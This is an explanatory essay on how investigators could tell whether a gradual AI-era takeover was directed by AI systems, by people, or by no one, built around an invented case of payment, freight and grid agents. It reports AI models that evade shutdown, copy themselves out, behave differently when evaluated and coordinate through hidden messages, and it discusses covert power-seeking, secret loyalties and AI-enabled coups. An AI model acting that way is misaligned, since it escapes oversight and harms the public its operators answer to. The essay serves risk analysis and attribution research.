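# Who is behind a diffuse takeover: AI systems, people, or no one in particular?

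## What is a diffuse takeover, and what are the three explanations of one?

A diffuse takeover is a lasting, catastrophic shift of power that happens through many small steps in many places, rather than through a single visible seizure like a military coup. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) discuss this possibility because control over parts of an economy or a state could pass to automated systems one contract or software update at a time. People who noticed the takeover late would have to work out from scattered evidence what had caused it. There are three competing explanations: AI systems pursued the outcome themselves, a group of people directed it, or many actors produced it together without anyone planning it.

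Attribution means deciding, from evidence, who or what caused an event and at whose direction. It matters because the remedies for different causes conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises crisis exercises in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent.

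### The basic terms

"Diffuse takeover" is a descriptive label rather than a settled technical term, and researchers use several related terms. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use "permanent human disempowerment" for a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people stay alive and prosperous. A diffuse takeover could end in that state, but the standard is strict because nobody could confirm in the first few years that the loss was permanent. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) separates gradual from sudden loss of control, which describes how fast control is lost but not whether the loss is spread over many places. Chin also gives a workable threshold for "catastrophic" harm, such as several million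 deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. A diffuse takeover could meet that threshold through disruption alone, without any deaths.

A drawback of the word "takeover" is that it suggests someone takes control. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because enough disruption from AI would cause that loss by itself. The term therefore has to cover cases whether or not anyone gained the power that others lost.

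An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take sequences of actions towards a goal. Its principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adds the condition that the system must *knowingly* cause harm against the developer's intent. It defines "knowingly" broadly, to include a learned instinctive bias, or a system whose training led it to honestly believe that a harmful action was good. But a system that causes harm purely by mistake is not misaligned under this definition. The paper's example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.

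### An invented case

In this invented case, automated systems come to control payments, freight and power dispatch (the ongoing choice of which power stations supply the grid) in several countries over 18 months, and no legislature can switch them off.

Banks first let AI agents place holds on suspicious transfers. Within half a year the agents are settling accounts between banks. Port and rail operators give agents control of slot booking and later routing. Grid operators do the same with dispatch after a hard winter in which the agents do better than control room staff. Every step has a contract and a plausible business case. Manual fallbacks lapse because nobody wants to pay for them, and the staff who knew how to run them find other work. In month 18 one parliament votes to suspend the payment agents. The operators reply that wages and fuel deliveries would stop within days, that the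 same agents clear payments for two neighbouring countries, and that no one is left who can run the system by hand. The agents keep running despite the vote, and attempts to build a replacement fail.

This case is a takeover, and not just extensive delegation, because the vote and the attempt to replace the system both failed. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over tasks does not disempower people while they keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. If the countries could rebuild a manual payment system in a year, this would only be a case of reckless dependence.

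Those facts do not settle who, if anyone, wanted the outcome. Each of the three explanations fits them.

- **AI-directed.** The agents worked towards this. They recommended the contracts, chose when to show good results and let the fallbacks lapse, in pursuit of a goal that no person had given them.
- **Human-directed.** A small group, perhaps inside a software supplier or a government, set the goal and used the agents to reach it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* deals with a faster relative of this, in which a few people with exclusive access to advanced AI use it to seize power.
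- **Undirected.** Each bank, port and grid operator did what its competitors were doing, and the sum was something none of them had planned. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the human work on which institutions depend, is the best-known account of this kind.

### Two questions behind the three answers

The three explanations differ in whether there was a common plan and, if so, whose it was. A common plan is a goal and a division of work that several actors share and adjust to one another. The takeover is undirected if there was no such plan, AI-directed if the plan came from AI systems, and human-directed if it came from people.

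The first question is only about plans that cover the whole outcome to be explained, which is control over several sectors in several countries that no one can take back. Without this condition, any competitive market would look like a conspiracy. Every bank in the invented case plans to cut costs, and a freight company might have a ruthless plan to control every port on a coast, but neither kind of plan counts.

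The second question is where the goal and plan came from. Knowing who did the work doesn't answer it, because AI agents do most of the work in all three versions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses catastrophic risks, and that *aligned* AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They add that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse more dangerous, though some approaches could in principle avoid this tradeoff. For the payment agents, this means that proof of their obedience would be strong evidence against an AI-directed takeover but would leave the possibility of a human-directed one fully open, since a human plotter needs obedient agents.

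Proof that AI systems disobeyed would not by itself show that they directed the takeover. A payment agent and a freight agent might both be misaligned, each in its own way, and never coordinate. A takeover made up of many such systems would still be undirected.

Chin's scheme is a useful check because it rates each risk on separate dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. One dimension, "entity", records whether the risk comes from humans, AI, or a combination of the two, which is close to the second question. Another, "polarity", separates harm by one agent from harm that arises between several agents and that nobody can trace to any one of them. Polarity differs from the first question because many agents can share one plan, so the number of agents involved is weak evidence about whether a plan existed.

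### Where the division comes from

In 2019 most writers on AI risk divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, although the chain of causes is often much longer.

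They proposed a third perspective, which they called structural. Technology can change the incentives and pressures people face, so that competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. They use the example of the First World War, which, on one prominent and still debated interpretation, European railways helped to bring on even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them. On this account, railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and many of them entered the war for defensive reasons.

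The perspectives differ on whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have greatly reduced the danger. In the misuse and accident perspectives it would have, and that agent is a malicious user or a careless engineer. The structural perspective assumes that such a change would often leave the risk about the same. Shah and colleagues later used this idea to define structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that no change to a single person's behaviour, or to a single system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented.

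Removing a single actor tests whether there was a single culprit, but not whether there was a common plan. In the invented case, removing one bank changes very little, because its competitors still automate. That suggests a structural explanation, but a well-organised conspiracy can also survive the loss of a member, and an AI system running in a thousand copies can survive the loss of one.

The 2019 scheme also had no separate category for an AI system with a plan of its own. Such a system would count as an accident, like the car that misreads the road, because it behaves in unintended ways. Shah and colleagues separated the two, calling the first misalignment and the second a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still groups them together. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions,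 next to ordinary unreliability.

### The invented case in TASRA's decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies societal-scale risks from AI by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the risk, whether the actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. It uses a decision tree, adapted from the fault trees of safety engineering. Five yes-or-no questions sort every societal-scale harm from AI into one of six types of risk.

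The first question is whether one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If dozens of firms in the invented case built the agents on models from several suppliers, the answer is no and the case is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell give a real precedent, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People could step in afterwards and reverse that damage, but the parliament in month 18 cannot do the same.

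If a single supplier built all the agents, the remaining branches of the tree depend on what the supplier expected and intended. If it did not expect a major effect on society, perhaps because it sold a modest fraud filter that banks repurposed for settlement, the case is Type 2, "bigger than expected". If it expected a large effect but no substantial risk, the case is Type 3, "worse than expected", a well-meant modernisation that went wrong. If it foresaw the harm and did not aim at it, but carried on because sales were good, the case is Type 4, willful indifference. If it intended harm, the case is Type 6, state weaponization, when it was mainly acting for a state, and Type 5, criminal weaponization, when it was not.

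Human-directed takeovers mostly fall under Types 5 and 6, but Critch and Russell ask about intent to *harm*. A group might take control of payments and power sincerely believing that it would govern better than parliaments do. It would intend the takeover but no harm, so it could end up in Type 4 with people who were merely indifferent.

The bigger difficulty is that the tree has no branch for AI-directed takeovers. From the second question on, it sorts cases by what the *creators* expected and intended. If the agents had secretly worked towards control, the case would be Type 1 if there were many suppliers. With one supplier, it would be Type 2 if the supplier had expected little effect, Type 3 if it had expected a good one, and Type 4 if it had known the danger and gone ahead. An undirected takeover can also be any of these four types. So the tree cannot separate AI-directed takeovers from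 undirected ones, and these are probably the two explanations that are hardest to tell apart in practice. This reflects the taxonomy's purpose more than a flaw in it. Critch and Russell thought that most work on catastrophic risk had concentrated on a single misaligned system, and they wanted to draw attention to the dangers it had neglected.

Their story of the "production web" is one of these, and the closest in the taxonomy to the invented case. Competing companies sell software that helps managers, then replaces them. Fully automated companies are faster and prefer to trade with one another, and firms that keep human workers fall behind. Eventually companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing form a loop that needs no human input. The companies pursue a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives.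 Living standards rise at first. Auditors can't find a usable paper trail, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are running low.

Critch and Russell class the production web as Type 1, and it is undirected under the two-question scheme. Yet its companies pursue objectives at odds with human survival, from facilities that people can no longer shut down, so an investigator who arrived late could easily mistake it for an AI plot.

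Critch and Russell's focus on creators leaves out the people who use the technology. In the invented case, software firms build the agents, but banks and port operators delegate tasks to them. Critch and Russell separately discuss delegation from one person to one system, from many people to one system, and from many people to many systems. The invented case is of the last kind, where it can be hard to say even whom a given agent acts for. The freight agent serves the port operator, the shipping lines that book through it and perhaps the supplier that updates it.

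*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), a later paper, includes the missing branch. It classifies events by whether an intent to kill lay behind them and, if so, whether states, institutions, individuals or AI itself held that intent. It covers the killing of all or nearly all humans, which is narrower than a loss of power, but the same structure applies if one replaces "intent to kill" with "intent to take control".

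One of their conventions applies less well to diffuse takeovers. Following the criminal-law doctrine of transferred intent, they count an event as intentional if someone meant to kill a few people and nearly everyone died as a result. If a group plotted to capture one country's payment system, and competitive pressure then spread the same arrangement across a continent, the whole takeover would count as human-directed under this doctrine. It seems better to attribute only the first part to people and say that nobody directed the rest, since arresting the plotters would do little about it.

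| Scheme | AI-directed | Human-directed | Undirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Misuse | Structure, sometimes accident |
| Critch and Russell | No branch of its own; Types 1 to 4 | Types 5 and 6, sometimes 4 | Types 1 to 4 |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Misuse, unless the developer is the planner | Structural risks, mistakes |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Intent in AI itself | Intent in states, institutions or individuals | No intent |
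| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunctions | Malicious use | Systemic risks |

The matches are approximate. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user acting against the developer's wishes, so their scheme leaves out a takeover that the developer planned. They also warn that their areas do not cover everything and that they overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control.

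### Causing, intending, benefiting and being responsible

"Who is behind it?" can mean who caused the outcome, who intended it, who benefited from it, or who is responsible for it. These questions can have very different answers, as a real case that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss shows. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The disabled brake and, less directly, the pressure on the engineers were causes of the death. No one intended the death, and the unit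 stood to gain from a smoother ride but not from the crash. Who was responsible is open to argument, but it would be strange to say that no one was.

Benefit is the most misleading of the four kinds of evidence. Someone benefits from almost any upheaval, planned or not, so a supplier that grows rich in the invented case has a motive, but its wealth doesn't prove that it planned anything. Heavy use also doesn't show that users benefited. Critch and Russell describe an email assistant that learns to make people anxious about their correspondence, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. Users rely on it more and more, even though it leaves them worse off.

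People can also be responsible for harm they did not intend, as the supplier in Type 4 plainly is. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah observed that the usual labels blur this distinction. When a product fails, "accident" sounds to him like an accusation, and people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter pointed to harm that is negligent but unintended, which falls between accident and misuse. An "undirected" takeover is one without a common plan. It may still involve a good deal of negligence, so the term should not suggest that no one is to blame.

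Each of the four also has its own kind of evidence. Command logs bear on causes, while instructions, messages and training records bear on intentions. Ownership and cash flows show who benefited, and contracts, ignored warnings and the law bear on responsibility. A log entry showing that a payment agent deleted the last manual fallback would establish a cause but not the agent's intention, because the entry would look the same whether the agent was seeking control, following a hidden instruction or clearing out unused code.

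## What would a takeover directed by AI systems look like?

In the AI-directed version of the invented case, the payment, freight and dispatch agents worked towards control that nobody had asked them to take. That version is worth investigating only if there is some reason to think AI systems would pursue control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out such a reason in six steps that lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's long-term future. Each step assumes the ones before it, so a sceptic needs to refute only one. Carlsmith first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

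### From useful agents to the loss of human control

**Such systems become possible.** Carlsmith means AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world good enough to show what they would gain by holding power over people. He gave a 65% chance that building them would be possible and affordable by 2070. The technology may never get that far, though the case for doubt is weaker than it was in 2021. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes agents that complete tasks which would take a person hours, days or even weeks. Completing long tasks is decent evidence of planning but weaker evidence of strategic awareness, because an agent can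 spend days rewriting software without working out what it would gain from control over its operators.

**People have strong reasons to build AI systems that plan.** Carlsmith argues that companies and armies pursue long-range goals in changing conditions and will pay to automate that work. He takes seriously the objection that much of the economy might instead run on narrow tools that translate, classify or predict without planning, and he notes that people have often been wrong about which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

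He adds that the planner could be made up of several systems. In his example, one system proposes business plans, another predicts what they would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks. Together, the four systems pursue higher long-term earnings for the company, though none of them does so alone. An investigator who examined each payment agent separately could miss such a planner.

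**It is much harder to build a safe AI system than one that merely looks safe.** Developers often reward something measurable that only roughly matches what they want. In one boat-racing game, they rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks. A system can learn the wrong goal even when the measure is perfect. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits.

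Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that such errors happen but sees no reason to expect them to become catastrophic. For example, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but no cause for worry. He argues that the vivid examples mostly involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says is far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused for the right moral reasons.

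Carlsmith had already distinguished understanding a goal from pursuing it. A system with different goals would also have reason to give the reassuring answer if that helped it get deployed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list findings that models adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, so a chat reply can't settle what a model's goals are. But these findings don't refute Thorstad's point about scale, because a model that behaves well for a test may have no goal beyond passing it.

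**Some of the AI systems seek power.** Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents reach many different goals. Power might attract an agent whose goals nobody knows because it keeps more outcomes open. Suppose the agent must choose between a door that leaves three outcomes open and a door that leaves only one. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, the chance that it prefers the first door is three in four. If the first door leaves 99 outcomes open and the second still leaves one, the chance is 99%. Money and computing capacity likewise give an agent more ways to reach almost any goal, as do staying switched on and keeping its goals safe from correction.

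An OpenAI experiment produced a simple version of this. Two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders still learned to take the ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them.

Misaligned AI systems don't always seek power. Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. That is harmful, but the system isn't trying to keep control of the grid, so the engineers can replace it.

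Thorstad's main objection applies here. Showing that power would help with many goals doesn't show that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, as Carlsmith's conclusion requires. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith replied to an older version of this objection that human restraint depends partly on circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because picking up the cheque need not hurt anyone and his doubt is about power taken at other people's expense.

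*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the claim with a formal model, in which an agent's possible futures form a branching tree of choices and chance events. The agent always picks the branch with the highest expected value to it. Its values are random, so no outcome is favored in advance. In this model, power is useful for most sets of values. But Tarsney also proves that no suitable measure of power ranks every pair of options. If each door in the example above led to two outcomes, knowing that agents tend to favor power would not help predict which door one would choose. The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

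This result seems hard to apply to a diffuse takeover, which consists mostly of small steps. In month three, for example, a payment agent might choose between wider settlement rights and access to a customer database, and it is unclear which would give it more power. The theory gives more reason to expect agents to resist losing control in month 18 than to scheme for a particular contract in month three.

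There is recent evidence for this step, but it is scattered. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators of lost control, including scheming, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and find that all seven have appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. Their examples include models that copied themselves to outside servers, deleted their successors or got round a shutdown mechanism. None of these findings shows one system combining such behaviours in a sustained pursuit of power. The report treats three or more indicators in a single case as a sign of its second-highest warning level. One indicator, gradual drift in a model's behaviour, doesn't require any intention.

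**The power-seeking grows until people cannot reverse it.** Carlsmith doesn't regard this as inevitable. He expects weaker systems to make clumsy attempts that people catch, which he calls warning shots, and thinks the response could well be enough. For example, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after high-profile accidents. But he worries that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect. More capable systems will also be better at foreseeing which attempts would fail, so the warnings could become rarer even if no one has fixed the cause. And some developers will go ahead anyway, for profit or for fear of a rival.

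This makes the argument hard to test, because it is compatible both with a series of incidents and with none. A year without incidents is at least as likely if the systems are safe, so it can't be evidence for an AI-directed takeover, though it is weaker evidence against one than it first appears. The published incidents have the opposite bias, since they include only those that somebody noticed. They show that models sometimes attempt these things, but we can learn little from them about how often an attempt succeeds unnoticed.

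**The result is a catastrophe.** One could object that AI systems might build a good future without human control. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with them may even be right in the end, but wants people to choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them. This last step of the argument hardly matters for attribution, because who planned the outcome doesn't depend on how good it is.

### Three routes to a common plan

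This kind of takeover does not require one dominant machine. Carlsmith compares people's position to that of chimpanzees, which have lost control of their future even though no single human rules the world. Copying also makes it cheap to have many AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a developer can spread the huge cost of training one model over millions of running instances. In the invented case, one copy might gain the right to approve new suppliers, another the right to hold suspicious transfers for longer, and a freight agent priority on a port's computers, and none of these gains would alarm an auditor on its own.

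Such gains could add up to a disaster even if the agents never coordinated, as in one of the scenarios that AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in 2019. But an AI-directed takeover requires a common plan, which the agents could reach through messages, shared training or similar reasoning.

**Messages** are the most familiar route. One agent tells another what it has gained and what it needs, through a chat channel, a shared file or a note in a database. Hammond and colleagues use the word collusion for cooperation between AI agents in settings where people want them to compete, and they include steganography, which means hiding messages inside innocent-looking content. This is the only one of the three routes that leaves communications for investigators to find, although they may not recognise a hidden message. It is also the route with a precedent. The evaluation group METR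 says that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

**Shared training** gives copies of a model the same starting dispositions, so they can act alike without exchanging messages. A copy in a bank and a copy in a port may, for example, favour the same kind of contract. Investigators could look for evidence of this in the training data, the version history and the behaviour of fresh copies put in the same situation. But a shared habit alone isn't a common plan. If every copy prefers longer contracts regardless of what the others do, the result is a correlated failure, like a fault in every car of one model.

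Systems that different companies trained separately could coordinate by **reasoning alike**. Each would predict what the others would probably do and act on that prediction. People do this in simple games. Two strangers who win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100, because those numbers stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

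Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on games of this kind. Some of the questions came from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players chose from a fixed set of answers and were told either to pick any answer, to guess a partner's choice or to try to match it. The basic score was the chance that two randomly drawn players agree. If eight players out of ten choose one answer and two choose another, 58 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, a score of about 64%.

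When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Their lead narrowed when they had to guess or coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. More reasoning did not help two open OpenAI models and sometimes made them worse. Agreement rose substantially when all the players came from the same model family.

These results suggest that the models matched one another largely by habit rather than by thinking about what the others would do, which makes this route hard to separate from shared training. Some games offered a reward for pure agreement and others a division of points, but none offered the players control over anything. The tests of longer reasoning also did not use the strongest models. The study shows that AI systems can converge without communicating, but not whether they would do so to gain power.

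An empty message log therefore counts against one route and leaves the other two almost untouched.

### What investigators should expect to find

**Gains that serve no identifiable person.** If the agents directed the takeover in the invented case, we would expect them to have collected some things that no owner wanted, such as spare computing capacity, dormant accounts or permissions with no use in their work. One of the seven indicators listed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is an agent seeking access beyond what its operators authorised. But a hurried engineer may also have granted an agent far more access than it needed and forgotten about it. Or the gains may serve someone behind a shell company that investigators haven't traced. The absence of such gains wouldn't rule out that the agents were in charge, either. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking system could rely mainly on peaceful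 means, such as selling useful services, and in that case its owners would get rich for a while.

**Action that continues against the principals' instructions.** The parliament's failed vote is poor evidence that the agents defied their principals, because they took their orders from the operators, who wanted them to keep running. It would be more telling if the agents had carried on after the operators ordered them to stop. Even then, they might only have been finishing their work, which is how Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the shutdown cases: models got round shutdown mechanisms to continue a task. An agent might also have received conflicting orders from a bank and a supplier, or a person with higher access might have cancelled the stop. A case would be more helpful if the agent had no task left to finish and nobody had countermanded the order to stop.

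If AI agents were following a shared plan, banks, ports and grid operators with no business ties would see similar moves at about the same time, such as requests for longer contracts and neglect of manual fallbacks. A routine update from a supplier they all use would have the same effect. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar systems as a risk in its own right, and in Aharon and colleagues' games the models agreed more than people did even when nobody had asked them to coordinate. Similar models are therefore likely to behave alike, with or without a plan. A person could also cause the pattern by training a model with a secret loyalty, so that it serves one person or group wherever it runs. Similar behaviour would be more surprising among models from different developers that faced different commercial pressures.

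**Adaptation when blocked.** Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid the clean-up. If a bank withdraws a power-seeking agent's right to approve suppliers, the agent can be expected to look for the same influence elsewhere, perhaps through another department or another copy of itself. But adaptation alone doesn't show that AI systems are directing a takeover, because any competent agent looks for a way round an obstacle. A payment agent that routes wages through a second bank when the first bank's system is down is doing its job. A person steering the agents from outside would also change course after a setback.

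It is easier to test whether the agent was only trying to get the wages paid than whether it was acting for a person. Investigators could pay the wages through another channel while keeping the agent's access closed. An agent that cared only about the payment would then have no reason to keep trying to regain access. If it kept trying, that would be hard to explain as diligence, but investigators still wouldn't know whether it wanted the access for itself or for someone else.

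## What would a takeover directed by people look like?

Without AI, the small group behind the human-directed version of the invented case would have needed accomplices in every bank, port and grid control room who all kept quiet for 18 months. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove the need for accomplices: AI workers loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

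### How AI replaces human helpers

Coup leaders depend on people who can refuse their orders and later testify about them. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted against the decree within hours. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him by phone to drag the lawmakers out.

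**AI workers loyal to one leader** would replace soldiers, police and officials. *Loyal* here means only that a system follows the leader's orders or serves the leader's interests. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay on autocracy, explains that this appeals to rulers because their most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous. Rulers have usually appointed mediocre people they could trust and accepted bad government as a result, but AI offers them subordinates who are both capable and obedient. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said with satisfaction that some of its presenters don't exist and so can't be arrested. Such presenters also can't protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she walked into a live broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

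A model may favour its boss even if nobody has tampered with it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) asked eight leading models for investment recommendations at a fictional company, where spending now would bring a payoff later. Across 5,757 trials, the models served the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to. Favouring a boss's bonus is much less serious than helping with a coup, but the result means that favouritism in a model isn't proof that someone put it there.

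**Secret loyalties** would let a person use AI systems that belong to someone else. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term for a model that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. That actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. In the invented case, every bank would believe it was running its own payment agent, and bank staff could not confess to a conspiracy they had no part in.

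The evidence for this mechanism covers only its simplest forms. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, distinguishes loyalties by how often they are active and how much discretion the model has. A model with a narrow loyalty takes one set action when it sees a set signal, while a model with a broad loyalty looks for chances to help in every situation. A diffuse takeover would probably need a broad loyalty, since nobody could write out 18 months of contract decisions in advance. It is not yet known whether current methods can produce one. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside audits mostly missed a narrow loyalty in small test models, while checks of the training data found it.

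**Exclusive access** to the strongest systems would let plotters do without the experts they would otherwise need, such as strategists, lawyers and hackers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the systems that AI companies use internally, which governments know little about. It argues that a small group could use them to run a coup, whereas earlier coups took many conspirators. In the invented case, a supplier might use an unreleased model to work out which contracts to seek and in what order. The payment agents the supplier sold could be ordinary, so investigators who examined them would find nothing wrong.

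A plot is much more likely to stay secret with fewer helpers. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance of talking during the 18 months, independently of the others. The chance that everyone stays silent is about 0.7% with 500 helpers and 95% with five. Real helpers aren't independent, because one arrest can frighten the rest into talking, but accounting for this would not eliminate the difference. Investigators get machine records in place of witnesses. These records can be very detailed, but investigators have to find them rather than wait for a defector to come forward, and the plotters may own the computer that holds them.

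### States, factions and terrorist networks

*AI Integrity* (2026) compares the motives, abilities and access of nation states, insiders and terrorists who might tamper with AI systems. The table adapts those profiles to a takeover and adds the expected command structure.

| | State | Company, or faction inside a state | Terrorist network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely aims | Leverage over rival countries, intelligence, sabotage | Lasting political or commercial control, perhaps in the belief that it would govern better | Advancing a political cause, weakening an enemy |
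| Resources | Few limits on money; skilled hackers, recruited insiders, access through suppliers | Legitimate access to models, training systems or public offices | Little money and limited expertise; mostly access from outside |
| Command structure | Agencies with orders, budgets and approvals | A few leaders using an existing hierarchy whose other members don't know the aim | Small cells, sometimes joined only by an ideology |

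*AI Integrity* also profiles misaligned AI, and describes it as having the same direct access to training systems and data as a human insider. Proof that the tampering came from inside a company would suggest that terrorists weren't responsible, but it wouldn't show whether an employee or an AI system was.

Each kind of actor has different reasons to claim or deny responsibility. A state caught tampering risks sanctions and diplomatic costs, so it would probably deny involvement until nobody could reverse the result. In March 2014, Vladimir Putin said that the armed men in Crimea were local self-defence forces. In April, after Russia had annexed the peninsula, he acknowledged that Russian troops had been there. A state might also reveal its control privately, since control over another country's payments works as a threat only if that country's government knows who has it.

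A company or faction can't easily deny involvement when its name is on the contracts, so it would more likely deny that a takeover had happened and describe the arrangement as modernisation or a successful emergency measure. Its members risk prosecution if people don't believe this. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, ranks the leaders of AI companies and state actors as the most worrying candidates. Company leaders can access the training systems and bypass monitoring, and they will be among the last people automation replaces.

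A terrorist network usually wants credit, because publicity brings it recruits and spreads fear. It is therefore an unlikely culprit in the invented case, where the plotters had to run banks and ports well for months without attracting attention. It would be more likely to wreck a payment system than to run one. It might still claim credit for a takeover it had no part in. A claim from any of the three is weak evidence unless it contains details that only the planners could know.

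### Signs of a human plan

**Preparation** by the people who gained would be better evidence of a plan than the gains themselves. Suppose a holding company bought three neglected freight terminals in month two, and the agents began sending traffic through them in month nine. The owner may have known what the agents would do, or may only have forecast it well. Investigators would ask whether the purchase made sense given what was known at the time. AI weakens this evidence because many investors may now have good forecasting models and reach the same conclusion. A loyal system could also make the purchases for its principal, through dozens of small companies, without the principal knowing about any particular purchase.

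**Payments and computing bills** are similarly limited as evidence of who is in charge. A plot with hundreds of human helpers has to pay them, but in the invented case the banks and ports pay for the agents that work against them. The plotters' own costs might be only a few weeks of rented computers. Records of those rentals could still be useful, because someone who tampers with a model may do part of the work on machines outside the developer's control. But an account in a person's name doesn't prove that the person was in charge, since an agent with access to money could rent computers under a borrowed identity.

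**Exemptions** are more specific evidence. If the payment agents hold suspicious transfers at every account except 40 that belong to one family, the pattern probably isn't chance. Investigators could test this by submitting pairs of transfers that match in size, history and destination and differ only in who appears to own the money. A capable agent could hide the favouritism better by clearing the family's transfers only a little faster and giving a plausible reason each time, or by favouring some strangers as well, and investigators would then need thousands of pairs to detect it.

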